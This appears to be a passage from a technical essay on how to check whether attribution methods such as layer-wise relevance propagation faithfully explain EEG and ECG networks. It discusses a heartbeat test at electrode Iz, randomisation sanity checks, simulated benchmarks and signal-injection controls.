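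A reasonable value for *m* is therefore well below 0.8, perhaps 0.3. The pass could still be good evidence for LRP. An unfaithful method with no preference among 60 electrodes would pick Iz one time in 60, so a faithful method would be 18 times as likely to pass. But an unfaithful method may well have a preference. If its scores grow with the voltage, for instance, it might favour Iz because the artefact is large there, and the ratio could fall close to 1 or below it.

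## Would a faulty explanation method have passed too?

A map concentrated at Iz is good evidence for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only if an unfaithful method would probably have produced a different map. The heartbeat study applied only LRP to its heartbeat model. Its results on other tasks provide a little evidence on this question, as do experiments that scramble a network or its labels to see whether the map changes.

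### How much a pass is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a method is faithful. As before, a faithful method passes with probability *m*, the probability that the model relies on Iz, and an unfaithful method passes with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is faithful, given a pass, is

*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.5 and *m* be 0.9. If unfaithful methods pass 60 per cent of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, only slightly above *p*. If they pass 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

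A pass can even count against a method. If *m* is the more cautious 0.3 and *q* is still 0.6, a pass lowers the probability that the method is faithful from 0.5 to 0.33. This is because the model then probably relies on other electrodes, which a faithful map would show, while many unfaithful methods would highlight Iz anyway.

The five matching heartbeat maps are little more evidence of faithfulness than one would be, because a fault that favours Iz in one training run will usually favour it in the others too. If the runs were independent, an unfaithful method with a 60 per cent chance of passing each one would have only about an 8 per cent chance of passing all five.

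### A map that only follows the voltage

The most obvious worry is a method whose scores grow with the size of the signal. Gradient × input, and the epsilon rule that resembles it, multiply each voltage by a slope. Even if the slopes were random, larger voltages would still tend to get larger scores, ignoring signs. In an invented example with four average-referenced voltages of 4, 0, −2 and −2, and slopes drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the first electrode's score would be larger in absolute size than the third's about 70 per cent of the time.

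Suppose a faulty method merely copied the voltages around the moment it was meant to explain, and the experimenter added up these copies over many beats. Brain activity would hide the artefact in a single beat, but over 1,000 beats, unrelated activity of 20 microvolts would average out to about 0.6, well below an artefact of 4. The map would then show the average artefact and peak at the electrode where it was largest, quite possibly Iz, whatever the model was doing.

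A cruder method might follow the overall size of the signal, whether or not the heartbeat caused it. Its map might then highlight the forehead, where blinks produce large voltages, or Iz, where the neck muscles add noise.

The study provides some evidence against both faults. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also applied LRP to models that predict arousal and valence (how pleasant a feeling is) from the same recordings, and those maps looked quite different. For arousal, 15 electrodes had significantly more relevance than the rest, and Iz was not one of them. A method that followed only the overall voltage would have given much the same map for every task.

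The arousal maps can't rule out a method that copies the voltages around the explained moment, because a decision about arousal isn't tied to a heartbeat. The shape of the heartbeat map is more useful. The artefact reaches most of the scalp and fades gradually, so a copy of it should be broad, with a second region of opposite sign towards the forehead, but the published map has a single bright electrode.

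A method that only followed the voltage would therefore probably have failed. A method that depends partly on the network and partly on the signal is harder to rule out. To detect one, an experimenter has to change the network while keeping the recordings the same.

### Randomising the network or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this kind. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training examples right, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the original network learned about the true ones.

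For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights of Inception v3, an image network, in 17 steps, starting at the output. The explanations from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map at the last convolutional layer, both changed. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any network but can still produce what looks like a convincing explanation.

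Gradient × input had a mixed result that matters for LRP. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of the network were reset, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were reset. The random gradients had scrambled the signs, but the input image still determined where large scores could appear.

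The signs in the heartbeat maps differed from run to run, so the maps are read without them. Maps from a method related to gradient × input are most likely to stay similar after randomisation when they are read this way. The problem may be milder for EEG, where every electrode has some voltage, than for Adebayo and colleagues' images of handwritten digits, where the background is exactly zero and can never receive a score.

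### Objections to the randomisation test

A map that is the same for trained and untrained networks may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so both networks could respond to it. They designed tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a different map for an untrained one.

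Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original verdicts may have depended more on the tasks than on the methods. They also suspect that the randomisation test, when done carefully, is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

Their objection has limited bearing on the heartbeat test. Suppose LRP also highlighted Iz in an untrained LaBraM. LRP might be at fault, or the untrained network might really respond most to Iz because of the signal there. In either case, the map would peak at Iz without the network having learned anything about heartbeats, so a peak there in the trained network would be weak evidence that LRP had recovered a learned strategy.

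Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, object to using the test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they prove that a method that outputs pure noise gets an almost ideal score, because two noise maps are uncorrelated and the method therefore appears extremely sensitive to the change of weights. They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test, but better on a test that blurs the highlighted parts of an image and measures the effect on the network's output.

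A noisy method would nearly always fail the heartbeat test, however, since its map would rarely peak at Iz. The two tests therefore catch different faults:

| Method | Heartbeat test | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs noise | Fails | Passes |
| Copies the voltage at each beat | Passes, if a peak at Iz is enough | Fails |
| Faithful, and the model relies on Iz | Passes | Usually passes |

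The last entry includes the word "usually" because randomising only the upper layers may leave much of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks, including LaBraM, have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of an image network with such connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed. That was the right result, because the network had barely changed.

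Large values also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues' argument implies, for example, that a value four times as large as another makes the larger contribution to the next unit about 84 per cent of the time. A faithful map should therefore still highlight the larger value.

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map responds to the network at all. They also suggest counting only the inputs to which the untouched lower layers respond, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both refinements are hard to define in general and need adapting to each type of network. The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, resets an image Transformer layer by layer and reports correlations without signs, although Binder and colleagues, following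 earlier critics, argue for keeping the signs.

### Twelve methods on simulated EEG

The closest controlled comparison for the heartbeat test combines randomisation with known answers. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal placed artificial sources in a detailed computer model of a head and calculated the voltages these would produce at 62 electrodes. Each example lasted one second and was sampled 250 times a second. They added sensor noise and noise that imitates background brain activity.

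They set three tasks, each designed around one property of EEG.

In the temporal task, the network had to distinguish four kinds of brief deflection. Two were positive, at about 60 and 900 milliseconds, and two were negative, both at about 500 milliseconds but from different parts of the brain. The spectral task used bursts of rhythmic activity in four frequency bands, from 3–8 hertz up to 30–58 hertz. In the spatial task, the network had to classify a signal as coming from the left or right half of the brain.

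Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal trained a separate convolutional network for each task and repeated everything at five levels of noise. On the usual definition of the decibel, the signal's amplitude ranged from about two thirds of the noise's amplitude to about a fourteenth of it.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Spatial accuracy | Temporal accuracy | Spectral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
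| −12 dB | 94.3% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −19 dB | 82.1% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The score for the temporal and spectral tasks was the share of a map's relevance that fell where the signal had been inserted. DeepLift, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, scored best on both. LRP and gradient × input were close behind. Grad-CAM was poor at timing because it interpolates from a coarse map.

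The spatial task needed a different measure because volume conduction carries the signal to every electrode. The researchers used cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two maps regardless of their overall size. They randomised the weights and, in a separate test, the labels, and recorded how similar the new maps were to the originals.

| Method | Match with the true scalp pattern | Map after randomising weights or labels |
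|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Among the best | Changed |
| ScoreCAM | Among the best | Stayed similar |
| GradCAM++, FullGrad | Good | Stayed similar |
| DeepLift, LRP, gradient × input | Fairly good | Changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Among the worst | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Among the worst | Stayed similar |

ScoreCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad thus matched the true pattern well but changed little under randomisation, when the network had nothing useful to explain. An experimenter who only checked whether their maps looked right would have passed all three. The plain gradient, the most common method in the EEG studies that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal reviewed, also changed little.

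Cosine similarity may have made it easier for such methods to score well. Suppose the true pattern over four electrodes is 4, 3, 2, 1. A flat map, 1, 1, 1, 1, has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with it, while a map that picks out only the strongest electrode, 4, 0, 0, 0, has a similarity of 0.73. The flat map scores higher even though it doesn't distinguish between the electrodes. The heartbeat test reverses this ranking, because a flat map fails and a map with a single peak in the right place passes.

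The lower spatial scores of LRP are not necessarily errors, because a faithful map needn't match the pattern of the signal.

The simulation is good evidence for LRP, which was accurate and responded to both kinds of randomisation in all three tasks. This is partly why Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues chose the method. But the simulation used small convolutional networks with simple activation functions, for which the epsilon rule gives nearly the same scores as gradient × input. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal leave Transformers to future work, and LaBraM's attention and normalisation layers need LRP rules that the simulation didn't test.

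### What recordings of the heart and brain add

Results on real recordings are less favourable to attribution methods in general, and they conflict on LRP. Most come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), where doctors know the shape of a heartbeat well.

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, tested explanation methods on a task with a known strategy. They trained networks to predict the height of a particular wave in each of the twelve traces, called leads, of a standard ECG. A good map should highlight the relevant lead at the time of that wave. They compared LRP with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one) and saliency (the size of the gradient at the real input). They report that most methods other than saliency failed to focus on the right moment.

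In the EEG simulation, saliency was among the methods that responded poorly to randomisation, while LRP did well on timing. Part of the disagreement may come from the models. For example, a network could estimate the height of one wave from neighbouring beats, and relevance outside that wave would then be correct.

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, had earlier tested whether eleven methods could locate abnormal beats in eight seconds of ECG. They used only examples the network had classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence, so that a bad map would be less likely to reflect a bad prediction. The highest point of the map fell on an abnormal beat 70 per cent of the time for Grad-CAM, 22.5 per cent for LRP and 18.6 per cent for random maps.

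LRP may still be able to locate heartbeats, since its results depend on the chosen rules and on the network. For the same reason, a pass with one configuration on LaBraM is weak evidence that LRP would work with other rules or networks.

The largest of these comparisons is *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026). It used 873,710 ECGs, each reduced to a single representative beat, from 192,257 patients. Arends and colleagues trained 90 convolutional networks, ten for each of nine conditions such as atrial fibrillation, with a different random starting point for each of the ten. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every condition. They then applied twelve attribution methods, not including LRP, and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

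Explanation methods often gave very different maps for the same model and ECG. Correlations between methods with different mathematical foundations were uniformly low. Among methods that compare the input with a reference, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96.

The maps also varied between models that differed only in their random starting point. The average correlation between maps was 0.52, ranging from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Arends and colleagues point out that the maps may reflect real differences between the models, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features.

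They randomised the weights of one model, an atrial fibrillation detector, layer by layer. The correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for saliency, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation, even after they randomised the whole network.

Lastly, they replaced the highest-scoring 30 per cent of data points with values interpolated from their neighbours. With SmoothGrad's scores, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. With Grad-CAM's, it fell only to 0.92, although Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test.

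SmoothGrad was thus the most consistent of the twelve methods and the best at finding points that the networks needed, but its maps depended only partly on what the networks had learned, which may explain some of its consistency. The five heartbeat runs could in principle agree for a similar reason, although the difference between the arousal and valence maps makes this less likely.

*Consistency of Feature Importance Algorithms for Interpretable EEG Abnormality Detection* (Knispel, Brenner and colleagues, 2022) compares four explanation methods on a network that classifies real EEG recordings as normal or abnormal. LRP, DeepLift and integrated gradients agreed closely, while guided Grad-CAM differed. Knispel and colleagues take the agreement as a reason for some trust in the three methods.

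Their experiment included an accidental control, because they arranged 21 electrodes on a 35-cell grid and filled the 14 empty cells with zeros. Guided Grad-CAM assigned these cells some importance, which was a clear warning sign, while the other three methods assigned them little. But gradient × input scores any zero input as zero, whatever the network does, and the three methods that agreed are closely related to it. So their success on the empty cells is largely automatic, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods would be.

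Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues mention concurrent work by Širca and colleagues, who apply the same version of LRP to EEG foundation models and propose treating plausible maps as a sign of a good model. That inference works only if we already know that LRP would produce implausible maps for a bad model.

### Controls for the heartbeat test

The heartbeat test would be much more informative with a few additional maps. Each would show whether a particular fault can produce a peak at Iz.

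| Control | Fault it would expose | Result to expect from a faithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The map doesn't depend on learning | No regular peak at Iz |
| Shuffled R-peak labels | The map doesn't depend on the task | Relevance no longer concentrated at Iz |
| Plain average artefact | The map copies the signal | A map that differs from the average artefact |
| Several unrelated methods | The result is peculiar to one method, or any method would pass | Agreement among the better methods, failure of the worse ones |
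| Score fixed in advance | The experimenter chooses a favourable reading afterwards | A pass by the stated rule |

An experimenter could test untrained networks by giving LaBraM random weights 20 times and counting how often Iz ranks first. If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of 60 electrodes, this would happen about once in three such experiments. The count gives a rough estimate of *q* for methods that ignore what the network has learned. Even if Iz never ranked first, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, since a rate that high would produce no cases in 20 tries about one time in twenty. With *p* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.9, that rate would still give a probability of 0.87 after a pass. With 100 random networks and no cases, the upper limit would drop to about 3 per cent.

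Testing the pretrained network with an untrained output layer would also be useful, because a preference for Iz that came from the shared pretraining would have appeared in all five runs.

Shifting all the labels by the same amount would not break their link to the heartbeat. If the labels came 300 milliseconds late, a network could still detect each R-peak and output a beat 300 milliseconds later. A faithful map should still place relevance at the real R-peak, so this would be a good test of timing.

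The experimenter could break the link between the EEG and the labels by shifting the labels in each four-second window by a different random amount, which would leave the spacing of the beats about the same. The network would then have to train without the heartbeat study's early stopping until it had memorised the examples, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test. Otherwise it would learn almost nothing, and there would be no strategy to map.

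Yona and Greenfeld's approach suggests a further control, which is to use the same recordings for a different task with a different known answer. The AffectiveVR recordings include eye tracking, so one could train LaBraM to detect blinks. The relevance should then move from Iz to the forehead.

The **average artefact** is the EEG counterpart of the edge detector. It is the voltage at each electrode averaged over all R-peaks, so computing it requires no network. If this map also peaks at Iz, as it might, given the physiology, then a peak at Iz alone can't distinguish LRP from a simple average. The comparison would have to use finer features, such as how quickly the scores fall off around Iz.

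Comparing individual people would be especially useful for checking whether LRP merely copies the signal. In someone whose artefact is largest to the left of Iz, the average would peak on the left. If the LRP maps moved from person to person exactly as the averages did, that would suggest copying, which would be an unlikely explanation if the maps stayed at Iz.

The heartbeat test should cover several explanation methods, including some that work differently from gradient × input, since methods similar to it may share its faults. It would also help to include methods with a bad record, such as guided backpropagation. If guided backpropagation also passed, the test would be too easy.

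Wagner and colleagues' measure for ECG leads could easily be adapted into a score fixed in advance. For each decision, one computes the overall size of the relevance scores at each electrode and divides the value for Iz by the sum over all electrodes. Positive and negative scores can't cancel because this is done before adding up decisions. A second score could be the share of relevance within 50 milliseconds of an R-peak.

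The experimenter also has to say beforehand which electrodes count as a pass. With *m* at 0.3, a faithful method is 18 times as likely to pass at Iz as one that picks among 60 electrodes at random. If the model relies on one of the ten lowest electrodes with probability 0.7, a faithful method is only about 4 times as likely to pass anywhere in that group, because the random method hits it one time in six. An experimenter who predicts Iz but would have accepted any of its neighbours has run the weaker test. The threshold for a pass can come from the controls, for instance the share of relevance at Iz that only one in twenty maps from untrained networks exceeds.

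## Can removing, adding or planting a signal make the answer more certain?

The least certain step in the heartbeat test is the claim that LaBraM relies on Iz. Based on knowledge of the heart, the probability *m* that this is true is perhaps 0.3. An experimenter can get a more certain answer by changing the recordings and observing the model's output. If the detector fails when Iz goes flat but keeps working when any other electrode goes flat, it needs Iz, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an attribution method.

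The drawback of changing the recordings is that they are no longer ordinary EEG. The more an experimenter controls what a network can use, the less the test resembles the cases for which people want explanations.

### Removing the heart's signal

In *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to tell a patient's sex from EEG. Many diseases are more common in one sex, so a network meant to detect a disease could use sex as a shortcut. They trained the sex classifier on 1,140 patients and tested it on 142 others, with a majority vote over 50 four-second segments per patient.

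The network had only two trainable layers. The first compared the EEG with 16 patterns, each 76 milliseconds long and covering all 21 electrodes. In each of 40 overlapping windows, the network kept only the best match with each pattern, and the second layer turned the averages of these matches into a decision. The timing of the relevance is unusually trustworthy because nothing outside the best matches can affect the output.

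Relevance was concentrated at the QRS complex, but not at the T wave or when the pulse wave normally arrives. Jochmann and colleagues then removed artefacts with independent component analysis and trained new networks on the cleaned recordings. Their relevance was spread evenly over time, and balanced accuracy fell from 78 to 74 per cent.

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| EEG with artefacts | 78% |
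| EEG after artefact removal | 74% |
| Cleaned EEG, time points shuffled | 68% |
| Cleaned EEG, each electrode shifted in time by up to 200 ms | 61% (not significant) |
| A single ECG channel | 58% (not significant) |

The more even spread of relevance in the cleaned recordings is weak evidence for the attribution method. Its formula multiplies the learned patterns by the voltages, so large deflections tend to get large scores, and the cleaned recordings had fewer large deflections. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't involve relevance scores.

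Still, the fall in accuracy amounts to only about four to six of the 142 patients, and removing the heart signal may not fully explain it. The cleaning also removed components from eye movements, and it may have removed some brain activity. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how much cleaning can distort EEG. They gave clean EEG to a network that removes artefacts. Its output had much the same shape as the input, but the average error was roughly a third to a half of the size of the clean signal. A useful control for the sex detector would be to remove components of similar strength that are unrelated to the heart and see whether accuracy falls as much.

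The result for the single ECG channel is harder to interpret. If this network could detect a sex difference in the heart itself, one might expect it to succeed with the ECG alone. Jochmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise as the signal travels from the heart to the scalp through differently built bodies. The shuffled recordings fit this account, because the network needed the pattern across electrodes but not the waveforms. But one ECG channel contains much less information than the twelve leads that other researchers' networks have used to detect sex, so the heart itself may also contribute.

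### Keeping the network or training a new one

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, explain why a fall in accuracy after removing a signal is ambiguous. The original network may fail only because the altered inputs are unlike those it was trained on. If the experimenter trains a new network instead, the result applies to that network and not to the one the relevance map explains.

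Retraining shows how much useful information is left in the data. The new sex detectors reached 74 per cent without most of the heart's signal, but the original network may have depended heavily on that signal. It is therefore better to check a relevance map against the original network, without retraining it.

*EEG-Xplain* (2026) masks the input features of EEG foundation models in order of attribution score and compares the resulting loss of confidence with the loss from masking in random order. It also checks whether masking features with higher scores has larger effects.

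Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues ran a similar check on their best movement model, using 596 test windows. They ranked the electrodes, blanked ten of them one after another, and measured how far the output shifted towards the opposite decision. They averaged this shift over the steps and windows.

| Order of blanking | Average movement of the output |
|---|---|
| LRP, ranked for each decision | 0.804 |
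| LRP, one summed map for all decisions | 0.393 |
| Gradient × input, ranked for each decision | 0.340 |
| Gradient × input, one summed map | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.052 |

This is good evidence that LRP finds electrodes that matter to this model, though ranking them by the size of their voltages would have been a harder comparison than a random order. The summed LRP map did about half as well as the separate rankings, so it is a rougher guide to individual decisions. The published heartbeat map is also a summed map.

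The same check for heartbeats would require no new training. If the detector relies on Iz alone, blanking Iz should reduce its balanced accuracy from 75 per cent to about 50, and blanking any other electrode should make little difference.

Blanking can even make two detectors give different outputs when they agree on every natural recording. In the invented example with average-referenced voltages of 4, 0, −2 and −2, one detector outputs the first voltage, and another outputs the sum of the other three with the sign reversed. Both give 4. If the experimenter sets the first voltage to 0, the first detector gives 0 and the second still gives 4.

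This works only because the edited voltages no longer add up to zero, whereas average-referenced voltages always do. If the experimenter instead sets the first electrode to zero before referencing, the raw voltages change from 8, 4, 2 and 2 to 0, 4, 2 and 2. Subtracting their mean leaves −2, 2, 0 and 0. Both detectors then give −2, so the experimenter can't tell them apart with this more natural edit.

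A flat line might also disturb a network for reasons that have nothing to do with heartbeats. One could avoid this by shifting the trace at Iz by, say, 300 milliseconds and leaving the other electrodes unchanged, so that each trace still looks normal by itself. The reported beats should then move by 300 milliseconds if the detector relies on Iz, and stay where they were if it relies on the other electrodes. A mixture of old and new positions would suggest that it uses both.

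### Adding a heartbeat at a chosen electrode

Blanking shows whether a network needs a signal. Adding the signal to an input that lacks it shows whether the signal is enough to change the decision.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure how much a network relies on a cue. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the network doesn't assign to the class associated with it, then add the cue and count how often the network switches to that class. If it switches more than 85 per cent of the time, they treat the network as relying on the cue. If it switches less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class they test, they treat the network as normal.

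For LaBraM, the experimenter could add an artificial heartbeat between two real ones, first at Iz and then at other electrodes, and count how often the model's answer changes from "no beat" to "beat". A high count only at Iz would strongly support the expected strategy. A low count would be less conclusive, because a detector that also uses the rhythm might miss a beat at an odd moment.

The experimenter could go further and train a new detector on heartbeats at an electrode of their choice. What follows is a design for such an experiment, not an account of one that somebody has carried out. If *x*_c(*t*) is the original voltage at the chosen electrode *c*, the new voltage is

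*y*_c(*t*) = *x*_c(*t*) + *a* Σₖ *h*(*t* − *t*ₖ)

Here *h* is the waveform of one heartbeat, *a* sets its size and *t*ₖ are the times of the artificial beats. The waveform could be an average of the real artefact. A realistic *a* would make the peak a few microvolts high.

The beat times should come from another person's ECG, and the labels should mark these artificial beats. The real heartbeats can then stay in the recording because they are unrelated to the labels. If one network is trained with the artificial beats at T7 and another with them at Cz, the map for the first should show relevance at T7 and the map for the second at Cz. A method that assigns high relevance to Iz whatever the network does would fail this test.

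The result also depends on whether the experimenter adds the peak before or after referencing, which here means subtracting the average of 64 electrodes. If the experimenter adds a peak of 4 microvolts before referencing, the chosen electrode keeps about 3.94 and each of the others changes by about −0.06, so the others together still contain the full signal. If the experimenter adds the peak after referencing, only the chosen electrode contains it, and any network that beats chance on new recordings must be using that electrode. This would raise *m* nearly to 1.

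However, a method that merely copied the voltages at each labelled beat would pass, because the signal it copies moves too.

Lam and colleagues have already used added artefacts to test explanations, but with eye, muscle and movement artefacts rather than heartbeats. They mixed recorded eye and muscle artefacts into clean EEG at ten strengths, seven of which made the artefact stronger than the EEG. They trained nine networks to remove artefacts and used SmoothGrad to explain how much signal each network removed. Because the added artefact was known exactly, they could measure how well the relevance matched it in time. They combined this with measures of frequency, stability and the effect of deleting the highest-scoring samples.

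The two networks that were worst at removing artefacts had the highest average explanation scores. When Lam and colleagues gave one network random weights, its explanation score rose slightly, while it became much worse at removing artefacts. An injection experiment would therefore need an untrained network as a control, even though shuffling the maps did lower the scores that depended on them. It would also have to use many electrodes, whereas these networks cleaned one channel at a time.

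### Planting a cue in the training data

Researchers have planted cues mostly in images, where it is easy to see whether a map highlights the right place. Varandas, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Quantified Explainability*, used pictures of ECG traces, each showing six heartbeats. One network learned to classify the last beat as normal or abnormal, and another learned to classify the first, with accuracies of 93.7 and 91.7 per cent. Each network was expected to rely on the labelled beat, so the relevance should have been at the end of the picture for the first network and at the beginning for the second.

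The relevance moved only partly with the label. A map that spread relevance evenly would have had 9.7 per cent of it in the box around the labelled beat. The plain gradient had about 30 per cent there for the last beat and 25 per cent for the first, while Grad-CAM had about 23 per cent for the last and 9 per cent for the first. Varandas and colleagues suspect that the networks also used the other beats, for instance to measure the time between R-peaks. A doctor would do that too, so relevance outside the box may be correct. Moving the label changes the expected strategy, but the network may still use a different one.

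Yang and Kim checked what their networks relied on. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, so that every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures.

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
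| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. Each network therefore needed its own part of the picture, the object or the scene, and could do without the other. A faithful method should give the object much more relevance in the object network than in the scene network. Among the attribution methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, while guided backpropagation outlined the object in both networks.

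Yang and Kim also varied how strongly a network relied on a cue. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them only reduced accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent. A good explanation method should reproduce this gradual change in reliance as well as locate the cue.

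Giving two networks the same inputs also solves the copying problem in the injection experiment. An experimenter could add two independent series of heartbeats to the same recordings, one at T7 and one at Cz, and train one network to detect the beats at T7 and the other to detect those at Cz. The experimenter would then apply the explanation method to both networks at a moment when beats occur at both electrodes. A method that copied the voltages would highlight T7 and Cz in both maps, but a faithful method should highlight T7 for the first network and Cz for the second.

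Another of Yang and Kim's tests is less convincing. They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture hardly changed the network's output. In over 80 per cent of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much more relevance than the area it covered. But the maps kept only positive scores, so this is weak evidence against gradient × input and its relatives. If some of the dog's pixels contribute 5 and others −5, the dog has no overall effect, and a map without the negative scores will wrongly make it look important.

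LRP itself did fairly well in a test by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network on pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was then 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. This shows that the network could classify pictures from the background alone, but not that it made no use of the animals.

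They compared 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the relevance to the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The best method scored 0.70, two versions of LRP scored 0.65 and 0.69, and two gradient-based methods scored below 0.08. A second ideal map used each method's own map of the background without the animal, so a method could score well by being consistent, even if it was wrong. Against this map, every method scored at least 0.78, and one of the same two gradient-based methods scored highest, at 0.98. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) builds on this experiment to check a different test of faithfulness, and the test and the experiment give the same result for which of the compared methods is better.

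In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used their reliance measure to obtain networks that clearly did or did not depend on a planted cue. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, added to X-rays and photographs of dogs. The attribution methods they tested, which did not include LRP, could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective with the blur. The methods also gave false alarms, as their maps could highlight a cue even when the network didn't rely on it.

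In the heartbeat test, *q* is the chance of this kind of false alarm at Iz. To estimate it, one could train a network on an unrelated task, add heartbeats to its input at Iz, and confirm that they don't affect its output. Strong relevance at Iz would then be an error, unless positive and negative contributions cancelled each other out.

Results with planted cues don't transfer easily between kinds of data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets to control which features a network depended on, and found several faults in saliency maps and two other common kinds of explanation. Bastings and colleagues planted cues in text and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that a method's success depended on the task, the cue and other properties of the data.

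For recorded signals, success also depends on how the relevance is displayed. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a network trained on spoken digits in which only the zeros had added noise. The network used the noise as a cue, but the LRP scores revealed this only after they were converted from time points to frequencies. The noise extended over the whole recording, so no particular moment stood out. A heartbeat artefact is brief and easier to see in time, so a test that used only heartbeats would miss this weakness of time-point scores.

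### Networks with built-in algorithms

Even a network trained on a planted cue may learn something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in AttributionLab by setting a network's weights by hand to follow a rule they chose. They acknowledge that such networks and data may seem primitive compared with real ones, but see them as a laboratory for testing an explanation method before anyone relies on it.

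Researchers have built similar networks with the Transformer design that LaBraM uses. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer that runs it. InterpBench is a collection of Transformers trained to follow known algorithms in their internal steps, and their weights look more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do. Both are mainly used to test methods that trace a network's internal steps, and their inputs are symbols instead of voltages.

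A very simple EEG version could use a hand-built detector that outputs the voltage at Iz minus half the voltage at a neck electrode and ignores everything else. An attribution method that gave relevance to a third electrode would certainly be wrong, and one that never gave any to the neck electrode would have missed a suppressor. How the relevance is divided between the two electrodes would still depend on the baseline, as it does for any method. To test the LRP rules for attention, the detector would also need attention layers that contribute to its output, and those are much harder to set by hand.

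### Certainty and realism

Some studies compare relevance maps with expert judgement instead of trying to establish the network's strategy. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) asked heart specialists to mark the important parts of 20 ECGs and compared the marks with relevance maps. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the maps scored 0.47 on ordinary ECGs and 0.56 after conversion to a three-dimensional model of the heart. With the three-dimensional model, the overlap was higher when the diagnoses diverged (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps showed the disease even when the network's final decision was wrong. The maps may equally have highlighted what doctors look at rather than what the network used. The data are realistic,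 but the comparison only measures plausibility.

The rough comparison below covers how sure we can be of the model's strategy under each design and how closely each test resembles ordinary use.

| Design | Evidence about the strategy | Certainty | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert marks on ECGs | None | Low | High |
| Natural heartbeats | Physiology, and accuracy on new people | High for the heart as the source, low for the electrode | High |
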